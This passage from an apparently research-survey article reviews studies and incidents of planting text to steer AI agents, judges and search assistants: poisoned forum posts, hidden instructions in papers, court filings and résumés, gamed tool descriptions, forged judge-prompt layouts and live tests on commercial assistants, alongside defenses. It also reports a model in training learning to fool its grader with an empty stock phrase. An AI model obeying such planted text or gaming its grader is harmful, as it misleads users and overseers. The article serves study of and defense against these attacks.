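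After an early version of the paper appeared, the moderators of a Reddit community for medical supplements recognized that people were already planting content there and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 supplement questions. The agent received the altered page for 99 of them, and 46 reports mentioned a nonexistent compound.

Some of these conditions helped the attacker. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider would have to approximate. They also didn't test whether moderators would delete the comment before a search engine indexed it. But they made the attack harder by placing the text at the end of the page, where an agent is least likely to read it.

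The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without publishing false claims on the real web, but they did count the citations in those agents' reports. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 3 of 748 (0.4%) in OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's agent may be much less exposed to the attack, although agents can read pages they don't cite.

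### Blocking sources and checking text

The bluntest defense is to block sites that the public can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-generated content for Co-STORM, which removed the attack's route. The agent did not search more to compensate, and the average number of sources per report fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The score a grading model gave the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues say that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence of that. They argue that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and miss the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since owners' complaints about a kettle's hinge, for example, may appear only on the blocked sites. Blocking also doesn't stop an attacker from using an ordinary website.

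Filters for odd-looking text fail against well-written planted text. Perplexity measures how hard a passage is for a language model to predict, and gibberish scores high. Zhang and colleagues found that summaries with planted text had slightly lower perplexity than genuine ones, so a filter that removed the text with the highest perplexity would delete real people's comments first. Comparing the finished report with a clean one didn't reveal the attack either, because the attack changed so little of the report.

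A model could instead screen each page of user-generated content before the agent reads it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, or by 33% to 61% if the model screened every page. They did not measure how many planted texts the screening would catch.

### Warning the model

Chen and colleagues tested a warning prompt that told the agent to examine its sources, look for two or three independent ones, and treat web content as potentially hostile. The prompt cut the overall ASR from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. It did not lower the rate for citation chains on Gemini, which went from 65.9% to 68.2%. Looking for several sources may not help when the attacker has supplied three.

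The software around the model can matter more than the warning. Chen and colleagues found that running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw's standard setup raised the success rate of forged authority from 27.3% to 59.1%, while the same setup lowered the rate for the other two models. They did not identify which part of the setup was responsible.

Wen and colleagues compared five instructions on their manipulated shopping pages. The quality score in this table is a version of nDCG that uses each product's fit to the request instead of relevance. It runs from 0 to 100.

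| Added instruction | Gemma: target in top three | Gemma: quality | Qwen: target in top three | Qwen: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 68.6 | 78.3% | 63.6 |
| Demand clear support for important claims | 64.5% | 72.6 | 67.3% | 73.4 |
| Give reasons and citations for each pick | 64.6% | 39.9 | 85.8% | 57.8 |
| List evidence for and against before ranking | 49.9% | 74.4 | 39.1% | 77.4 |
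| Weigh claims across all the sources | 68.1% | 72.2 | 73.8% | 72.7 |
| Disregard text that tries to direct the model | 77.4% | 68.3 | 81.3% | 70.7 |

Telling the model to disregard instructions barely reduced the attacks, as expected if most of the pages won through false evidence. Asking for reasons and citations made Qwen's results worse, perhaps because a manipulated page supplies many reasons to cite. Listing the evidence first worked best and improved the rankings of both models. It worked less well with Devstral, where the target still reached the top three 73.2% of the time and quality fell from 59.2 to 56.3. Even in the best result in the table, the target reached the top three about five times as often as the honest page did.

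Agenda seeding raises a different difficulty because the planted page contains no command and may make no false statement about a rival. Luo and colleagues report that injection detectors missed it and that holding the agent to the user's original question did not stop it. Prompting the agent to verify claims lowered the attack's success rate but made the research less useful. They propose labelling each piece of information with its source. Labelling preserved the quality of the research, but an attacker can get around it by spreading the invented measure across several sites.

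### Demoting pages written for machines

The strongest defense in these studies was aimed at pages whose facts are all true, the most awkward kind to defend against. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) took ten candidate pages for each question and rewrote one to add features that answering models tend to favor, such as statistics, without changing what it said. A reranker chose five pages and a model wrote the answer. An attack counted as a success if the answer used the rewritten page as a source, which is a much weaker result than recommending a product. The success rate also doesn't show how much the rewriting helped, since a model would sometimes cite the original page anyway.

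Their system, GEO Defender, has two parts. The first retrains the reranker. For each page d it measures

r(d) = log(P_new(d) / P_old(d))

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the reranker assigns to the page before and after training. If a rewritten page falls from 0.30 to 0.10, r is about −1.1. Training pushes r for the rewritten page below r for its original version and for another relevant page. It also penalizes any difference in r between those two unaltered pages, so that their order relative to each other stays the same. The second part is a set of written notes on how to judge sources, which a model compiles from earlier successes and failures and the answering model reads with each question.

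The table shows average results for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares how much the models used unaltered pages when other pages had been rewritten with how much they used them when no page had been.

| Defense | ASR | Use of unaltered pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
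| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

On GPT-5.5, the warning prompt reduced ASR from 45.5% to 36.4%, but the use of unaltered pages fell from 89.7% to 71.7%. Much of the apparent protection came from the model citing fewer pages overall. GEO Defender's notes also reduce the use of unaltered pages. With the retrained reranker alone, GPT-5.5 had an ASR of 10.1% and used unaltered pages at 98.8% of the normal rate. Adding the notes halved the ASR to 5.0% but lowered the use of unaltered pages to 86.7% of the normal rate. GPT-5.5's ratings of answer quality hardly changed across the five models.

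Li and colleagues trained GEO Defender on only 36 examples from three rewriting methods, and it also worked on four methods it had not seen. They did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked. The greater harm may be to honest publishers. Li and colleagues accept that optimization and manipulation differ in intent rather than in technique, and their test pages contained no added falsehoods. If a laboratory rewrote its kettle noise test to make it easier for AI systems to use, as Bing's guidelines encourage, GEO Defender could move it down the list.

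## Tests and incidents in judging, peer review, hiring and tool choice

A model that judges essays, research papers or résumés gets them directly from their authors, so it will probably see any text hidden in them. Courts, conferences and recruiters also keep what people submit, so planted text is better documented in these settings than on the web. But those records usually prove only that someone planted the text. Showing that it worked also requires knowing that a model read the document and what the model would have decided without that text.

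### Automated judges

Developers often have one language model mark another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program that ignored the question could win a contest marked this way. The program returned the same short text every time, and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 marked it on three public benchmarks.

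| Benchmark | What the judge did | Fixed text | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Picked the better of two answers to 805 questions | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Picked the better of two answers to 500 questions | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Marked answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Text that merely praised itself won fewer than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The fixed text that succeeded imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt and contained a forged comparison between two empty answers. GPT-4 failed to identify where the candidate's answer ended and judged the forged comparison instead. AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates so that models can't win just by writing at length. Because the fixed text was short, the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

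Zheng and colleagues found part of the text by automated search against GPT-4. The rest of the text alone still scored 76.8% on AlpacaEval but fell behind the best models on the other two benchmarks. They presented the work as a proof of concept and did not report any developer cheating this way.

Judges can also reward empty text when nobody is attacking them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model using a judge that compared its answers to reference solutions, and the training collapsed. The model had learned to write only a stock opening phrase, with no solution after it, because the judge kept accepting that as correct. Training had optimized the model for the judge's effective objective, which differed from its stated one.

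They then gave several judges ten empty answers of this kind, some of them a single punctuation mark. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4%, o1 0.9% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.7%. To fix this, they cut 20,000 model-written answers to their first sentence, labelled them all as incorrect, and added them to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost no empty answers, including kinds that were not in the training data.

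By late 2026 the strongest judges also resisted simple appeals addressed to them. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took 300 pairs of answers and added a note to the wrong answer in each, stating that somebody had already verified it. The attack counted as a success if a judge chose correctly without the note but wrongly with it. Four of the judges in this table are decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each option without writing text.

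| Judge | Accuracy on hard pairs (JudgeBench) | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide (decision model) | 79.7% | 49.0% |
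| Kev-4B (decision model) | 66.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 65.6% | 77.3% |

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists planted content. Jev is much more accurate than Haiku, but the note fooled Jev ten times as often. An operator who picks a cheap judge from an accuracy leaderboard would not see this risk.

The improvement since 2024 is real but hard to measure because the tests differed. Subramanian told every judge to ignore claims about grading and gave them all the same notes. Zheng and colleagues gave no such warning and searched for text that worked specifically on GPT-4. A similar search against GPT-5.6 might find text that does better than 2.3%.

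Haiku's accuracy on these pairs rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the wrong answer carried a note, which suggests that it counted the note against the answer. This helps when the note was written by someone trying to cheat, but it could hurt an honest competitor if a rival can add text to their work, as anyone can by commenting on a forum page.

False evidence still works on judges that resist notes. When Subramanian tested them on answers with fake citations, about 30% of verdicts changed for every judge that writes its verdict out, including Opus with reasoning. Lengthening the worse answer changed only 1% to 6%, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain most of the 30%. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry, frightened or sad had a larger effect, changing 58% to 91% of verdicts. Two models checked whether the rewrites had kept their substance, and the rates were nearly the same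 for those that passed.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also found that appeals to authority and emotional tone swayed the 2026 judges it tested. An older bias, favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt, had almost disappeared. Zheng and colleagues' forgery relied partly on that bias, so it would have less to exploit now.

Newer models do not always perform better. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as referees in a role-playing game and added rhetoric to the cases they ruled on. The failure rate was 14.3% for GPT-5, 18.2% for GPT-5.4 and 7.2% for GPT-5.5. It was 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.1% for Sonnet 5.

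The wording of a judge's prompt can affect robustness as much as the choice of model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points in one set of tests. The researchers who ran those tests also attacked Alibaba's commercial judging platform. Its defenses stopped conventional attacks, but combining two methods raised average scores from about 1.5 to over 6.0.

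### Peer review

Scientific reviewing is similar, except that the model judges a paper instead of an answer, and the paper's acceptance is at stake. Several researchers have tested whether hidden instructions in papers improve the reviews that models write. The results depend mostly on how generously the model rates papers without them.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used 1,000 model-written reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Very simple hidden instructions produced acceptance rates of up to 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any hidden text, which already makes them useless as reviewers. Hidden instructions could raise their acceptance rates by at most five percentage points.

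*Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a smaller test, on two papers, of a hidden instruction like those that real authors had used. Without the instruction, the model rated the papers 8.3 and 8 on average, which left little room for the ratings to rise. With it, the model still listed weaknesses, although the instruction told it not to. The researchers concluded they could not call the instruction effective.

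*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a larger effect, from an experiment in which manipulation raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. The starting average left room for scores to rise. In the paper's own informal test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for critical comments. A fair test would therefore use weak papers, whose authors have the most to gain, and a model instructed to be strict.

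The incidents that prompted this research came to light in July 2025, when *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable treatment. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Nature* searched separately and found 18. The planting is beyond doubt because anyone could open the files and select the invisible text. Neither count shows that a model reviewed any of these papers or that a score changed.

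The authors disagreed about whether the text was justified. A co-author at KAIST in South Korea called it inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A co-author at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers who use AI where conferences forbid it. This defense is weak, because a trap for such reviewers has to make the model write something that a human reviewer never would. An instruction to praise the paper produces an ordinary good review, which benefits the author without revealing that the reviewer used AI.

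In their 2025 statement, the organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, treated hidden text as misconduct if it aimed at a favourable review, even though they had also forbidden reviewers to use language models. They accepted hidden text that only tests whether a reviewer used one. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that the ICLR 2026 organisers formally classed hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

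In 2026 ICML's organisers set such a trap themselves. They added hidden text to the PDFs they sent to reviewers, asking any language model to use two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, which allows some 14 billion pairs, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident. In March they announced that they had caught 506 reviewers breaking the no-AI policy they had been assigned to. The phrases appeared in 795 of their reviews, about 1% of all reviews. The organisers rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers.

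This is much better evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory than anything from the cheating authors, because the organisers knew what they had planted and could tell from the phrases when a model had complied. But it doesn't show that a hidden request for a higher score would have worked in those 795 cases. A model may be more likely to add two harmless phrases, since doing so doesn't conflict with writing an honest review. The trap may also have missed other model-written reviews, because a reviewer could have deleted the odd phrases before submitting or used a model that ignored the hidden text.

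### Court filings

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, filed a motion containing tiny white text on a white background. The text told any AI system reading the motion to agree with it and to treat an earlier ruling against him as an error. Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the docket on paper, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. They describe his ruling as apparently the first US decision to impose sanctions for such an attack on a court.

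Elliott certainly planted the hidden text, and it almost certainly failed. Spader wrote that his court does not use AI to review filings, so the text "had no impact on a ruling", according to the decision quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026). He still punished the attempt. Elliott had hidden more messages after receiving a warning, including a link to a SpongeBob video, and he now has to file everything on paper. The case continues. Spader also pointed out a gap in the court's new AI rules. They require lawyers to verify an AI tool's output, which doesn't help when an opponent has tampered with the input.

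Elliott said he was auditing the court to find out whether a machine was reading his filings. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026) quotes his argument that if an AI system encountered the instruction, the audit would have confirmed that the system existed. But a ruling in his favour would not have shown whether a model had obeyed him or a judge had agreed with him. ICML's organisers avoided this problem by asking for something that could only be explained by a model following the instruction.

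The reporters at 404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. It ruled against Elliott and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it was a single attempt with no clean copy of the motion for comparison, and a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models quickly pointed out hidden text and others did not.

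In an earlier Brazilian case, two lawyers hid white text in a petition to a labour court that used an AI system to read its filings. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes the text as an instruction to review the petition without challenging it. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court's system flagged the text and that the lawyers were fined about $16,000. This suggests that a model read the instruction but did not follow it.

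### Hiring

An applicant can gain an advantage with a screening model without hiding anything. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) compared human-written résumés with versions that language models had written for the same candidates. When the models acted as recruiters, they preferred their own versions to those written by humans or by other models, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

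In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the recruiter used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. If 20 in 100 candidates with human-written résumés were shortlisted, about 25 to 32 in 100 of the others would be. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

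In these simulations, writing like the employer's software helped to predict which applicants got through, so it was part of the system's effective objective, although no employer would list it as a requirement for an accountant. The applicants had not attacked the system. Many probably use whichever chatbot they already have, and some of those chatbots happen to match the recruiter's. Model-written documents have a similar advantage with a ranker that runs on the same model.

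Xu and colleagues cut the bias by more than half with simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing. They did not test whether real employers' systems show the same bias. Style would matter less if a company combined a model's score with fixed requirements, such as a licence or a degree.

Many real résumés also contain hidden text. In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding it in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. The hiring-software company Greenhouse put the share at about 1% of the résumés it processed. The two companies may have counted different things. Some hidden text is a list of job skills, an old trick for beating keyword filters that inflates relevance in the same way as a keyword-stuffed web page, while a hidden command to rate the candidate highly is task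 replacement.

These counts show that applicants plant text on a large scale, but not whether it works, partly because they include only the applicants who were caught. An applicant who gets an interview after adding a hidden command can't tell either, since the same résumé might have succeeded without it. An employer could test the effect by running a few thousand stored résumés through its system twice, once with the hidden text and once without it.

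### Tool choice

A model choosing a tool usually has even less information than a recruiter, because it has only the description written by the tool's maker. Many agents now get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih and colleagues (2025) offered models a tool and a copy that did the same job but had an edited description. The edits included assertive claims that the tool was the best choice, claims of active maintenance, usage examples, well-known names and impressive numbers. With the right edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the copy more than ten times as often as the original. The effects of the edits varied across the 17 models tested.

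Because both tools did the same thing, the test isolates the effect of the description, but it can't show how often good wording would beat a real difference in quality. The request gave no reason to prefer either tool, so the agent had to choose based on some feature of the text, and the user lost nothing when it picked the edited one. The user would be harmed if the better-described tool were slower, more expensive or worse at protecting private data.

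*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated the repeated revision of a tool's name and description, and raised how often models chose it from about 20% to as much as 81%. Text written for one model often worked on others. This differs from ordinary marketing mainly in persistence, since a human copywriter can also test several versions and keep the one that sells.

Agents favour some tools over equivalent ones even when nobody has tuned the descriptions. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) offered models several interchangeable tools and found that they often fixed on one provider or favoured whichever tool was listed first. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the tool's description matched the user's request. Their remedy was to narrow the list to tools that could do the job and then choose among them at random. This removes the advantage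 of having the most attractive description, but a maker can still get an unsuitable tool onto the shortlist by claiming abilities it lacks.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway. In the more recent agent-skill test, GPT-5.4-mini accepted nearly every invented skill, which suggests the problem persists, but the planted text was in search results rather than in a tool's own description.

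*COPEX* (2026) tested newer models against hostile text delivered through the Model Context Protocol. It measured whether attacks succeeded, not which tool an agent chose, so its rates can't be used to update Faghih and colleagues' figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each scored the same 1,892 trials, which showed how much such rates depend on the judge.

| Model under attack | Attack success, judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attack success, judged by GPT-5.5 |
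|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.9% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 74.1% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.0% | 80.3% |

Haiku reported fewer successful attacks than GPT-5.5 on the two Claude models and more on the other seven. A judge biased toward its own model family would produce this pattern. But the largest disagreement was over Llama, which neither judge's developer makes, so the two judges probably also used different criteria for success. Both judges rated the Claude models as much more resistant than the others, and that ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

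In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email, had begun secretly sending its own author a copy of every message, after earlier versions had worked properly. This is the best-known incident with a malicious tool, but it doesn't show that planted text can make an agent choose one tool over another, because developers had picked and installed the package themselves.

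## Experiments on live products

In a live trial, researchers publish the planted text themselves, ask a real product a question and check its answer. They know what they planted and when, whereas a judge or a conference organiser usually has to reconstruct this afterwards. In several such trials since 2024, the planted text changed the answers of commercial assistants. But in most of them, the researchers asked about things they had invented, or told the assistant which site to search.

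### A fictitious camera on Bing

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, put 50 pages for fictitious cameras, books and news outlets on their own web domain. They then asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, to choose among some of the fictitious cameras and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the fictitious camera 34.0% of the time when its page contained no planted command, and 59.4% of the time when the page contained a hidden one. It recommended the real brands 57.9% of the time. These rates can add up to more than 100% because an answer could recommend several cameras.

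In a simpler test with two invented cameras, Copilot recommended both every time when neither page contained a command. When one page did, Copilot recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Copilot had already been recommending that camera every time, so the command worked by making it recommend the other one less often.

The 59.4% rate applies only when Copilot is exposed to the researchers' pages, so it does not show what would happen if a shopper simply asked for a good camera. The queries listed the cameras by name and told Copilot to look for the invented ones on the researchers' own site. Nestaas and colleagues did this because new pages would not have ranked in an ordinary search, and they did not want to pollute real results by promoting them.

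They ran one test without that restriction, adding a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page that claimed the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. When asked a general question about the laboratory, Copilot and Perplexity both followed the footnote and often did not cite the laboratory's main website, even though it was the top search result. An ordinary search can evidently deliver a command to a live assistant. But few other people write about this laboratory, and its GitHub page already ranked well before the footnote was added.

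A command on one page could also promote a different site. This worked at most 25% of the time on Copilot, compared with 95% to 100% for commands on the promoted page itself. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page that contained the command. If a search engine punished the sites that benefited from such commands, a seller could get a rival punished by planting an easy-to-detect command in the rival's favour.

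Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem to the affected companies in March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged it and said it was building more protections. The exact rates are now mostly of historical interest, because hidden commands almost never worked on the newer models in SearchGEO.

### When every seller does it

In the same study, researchers had Copilot and Perplexity each recommend something from four competing listings, and varied how many contained a command planted by the seller. However many sellers had already planted commands, each honest seller would have gained by planting one too. Yet all four did worse when all of them planted commands than when none did.

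Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table illustrates it with invented numbers for two kettle sellers. Each cell gives the share of answers that recommend seller A's kettle, then the share that recommend seller B's.

| | B is honest | B plants a command |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 50%, 50% | 10%, 90% |
| **A plants a command** | 90%, 10% | 30%, 30% |

A gains 40 points by planting a command if B is honest, and 20 points if B plants one too. B faces the same choice, so both plant commands and end up at 30%, when each would have had 50% if neither had.

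The sellers lose because an assistant doesn't have to recommend anyone. Claude 3 Opus, which ran the Perplexity test, often refused to make a recommendation when it met several planted commands. A shopper may still prefer no recommendation to a manipulated one. Nestaas and colleagues measured how often products appeared in answers, not how well the answers served users.

The pattern was less tidy when the researchers had models choose among several news tools: a neutral one that gathered reports from many outlets, and others that each used a single outlet. Claude 3 Opus normally chose the neutral tool. One outlet could override this by making wildly exaggerated claims in its tool's description, but when several did so, Claude went back to the neutral tool or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral tool from the start, and each outlet had a reason to attack regardless of what the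 others did.

A penalty can remove the dilemma. In the kettle example, a seller would stay honest if the expected penalty for planting a command, such as delisting, outweighed 40 points. The expected penalty depends on how often the search engine catches offenders, so a severe rule that it rarely enforces may not be enough.

### Two journalists' trials

In December 2024 *The Guardian* tested ChatGPT's new search tool on a fake website with reviews of a camera. Without hidden text, the tool gave a balanced assessment (Bhaskar 2024, *Hidden text can trick ChatGPT into falsifying Search results*). When the page carried a hidden instruction to rate the camera favourably, ChatGPT did so despite the negative reviews on the same page (heise, *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*). Hidden text could sway the answer even when it contained no instruction (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT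 Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*), so teaching the model to ignore commands would not have been a complete fix.

The test shows that hidden text could override a page's visible text, but it doesn't show that the page could have outranked other camera sites to reach the model.

OpenAI did not comment on the specific case, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*, but said that it blocks malicious websites and was working on its defenses. The security company Tenable sent OpenAI a full report of a related weakness on 30 December, and OpenAI acknowledged it two weeks later. When Tenable published *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) on 24 March, it noted that OpenAI had not yet deployed a solution.

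The best-known trial since then used no hidden text. In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain wrote a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in its search results were repeating the page almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated the claim too. Claude did not, though Gizmodo says it may have been slower to find the page.

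This was purely a case of false evidence. The assistants were answering the question, but the only page on the subject was deliberately false.

The answers had changed by the time Gizmodo asked. Google's overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of famous technology reporters. When pressed for real information, it described Germain's title as the product of a single misleading or humorous source. Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had intervened, and they may have. But by then the web also contained articles about the hoax, and ChatGPT linked to some of them. An assistant with the same weakness would have improved once those articles were available. A second invented championship, with no press coverage, would have been a fairer test of any fix.

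*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google clarified its spam policies in May, after the BBC's investigation.

### Tracing a post into an answer

Germain could be sure the assistants were using his page because nobody else had reported on the championship he made up. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong et al., 2026) turned this idea into a method and applied it to ten AI search products: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese services.

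They first looked at where the products get their material. In March 2026 they asked each one the same 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Twenty sites supplied 70.8% of the citations on Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu, and 20.5% on DeepSeek. Some products cited their owners' sites more often than other products did. Baidu's sites made up 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other products.

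Many of the favoured sites let the public post, and the product does not control who may write on them. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and publish on 22 of the favoured sites, and found both steps easy or moderately difficult on 15.

In the publishing experiments, the researchers put markers (made-up names, phrases or numbers that should not occur anywhere else) in every article. Before publishing, they put the planned questions to all ten products to check that none already gave substantive answers about the invented subjects or produced any of the markers for the real ones. They also checked ordinary web searches, then published the articles and asked the same questions every day.

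Without markers, it is hard to rule out that an assistant took a claim from another page or would have made it anyway. If an unusual number was absent on Monday, appeared in a new article on Tuesday and turned up in an answer on Wednesday, it almost certainly came from that article. ICML's organisers relied on the same reasoning when they used rare phrases to catch reviewers.

A missing marker doesn't prove that an article had no influence, because a model might adopt the article's recommendation without repeating its peculiar number. A marker that appears shows that the text reached the answer, but not that the assistant changed its verdict or that a reader would believe it. To measure a changed recommendation, researchers would also need to know what the assistant recommended before the article was planted.

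The main experiment used 27 articles on three topics, spread across nine sites, and tracked ten products' answers for seven days. In that time, eight of the products cited an article on one of the topics, an invented concept. Articles on the other two topics did much worse.

| Topic | Products that cited an article | Answers with a citation, once a product had started citing | Answers with a marker, once a product had started citing | Answers with a citation, all products and days (estimate) |
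|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |

The third and fourth columns leave out every product that never cited an article, so they overstate the results for the two weaker topics. The last column corrects for this. Of the 1,004 answers in the week, 176 cited an article, and 129 of those were about the invented concept, 31 about the product and 16 about the opinion. The estimates assume that each topic accounted for a third of the answers.

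Citing an article often had no visible effect on the text of the answer. Once Perplexity began citing articles about the concept, it did so in 37.1% of its answers but never reproduced a marker. Doubao, owned by ByteDance, reproduced a marker in 65.7% of its answers.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and household products. Nine produced at least one citation or marker, and 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a planted post. The effect was therefore not limited to the first concept, although the test still covered only invented topics.

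The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In each of five matched pairs of articles about obscure places, the article on a frequently cited site appeared in answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear at all, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. On one popular site, a single post received 24 citations and a set of 20 posts received 128. Each quantity of posts was about a different invented topic, so the topics may explain some of that difference.

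Liu and colleagues removed all 27 articles after eleven days, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the concept over the next four days. A site that removes a false post may therefore have to wait before search products stop citing it.

### Fourteen dollars

Liu and colleagues also hired one of the companies that sell visibility in AI answers. They made up an imaging technique, confirmed that none of the ten products or three web search engines had any information about it, and paid $14 for the cheapest package. The company confirmed payment at 18:16 and had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites by 18:44. At 19:44, Doubao cited one of the posts in an answer that contained the markers.

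The citation appeared within an hour of the company delivering its posts, and 88 minutes after payment. The markers provide unusually strong evidence linking the payment to the answer, but the test covered only one purchase, one topic and one product, so it can't show how often such companies succeed. The task was also easy, because the question named a technique that nobody else had ever described. The posts came from accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses, which suggests that the company had not set them up for this customer.

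Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten providers. The providers of ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi acknowledged the report and indicated they would consider it in future development.

### Old spam mostly fails

A study by some of the same researchers seems to point the other way. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether spam that works on Google also works on AI search. The researchers collected 1,000 real spam pages from Google's top 50 results, 200 for each of five old techniques, such as keyword stuffing and networks of sites that link to one another. They then entered the matching search terms into nine AI search products, three times each.

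The products kept out 99.78% of the spam. Averaged over the nine, 1,000 attempts would go roughly like this:

- In 157, the product answers without searching.
- In 828, it searches but does not retrieve the spam page.
- In 13, it retrieves the page but does not cite it.
- In the remaining 2, it cites the page.

The same calculation leaves about 16 citations per 1,000 attempts for Komo, a small AI search engine, 6 for Perplexity and none for ChatGPT.

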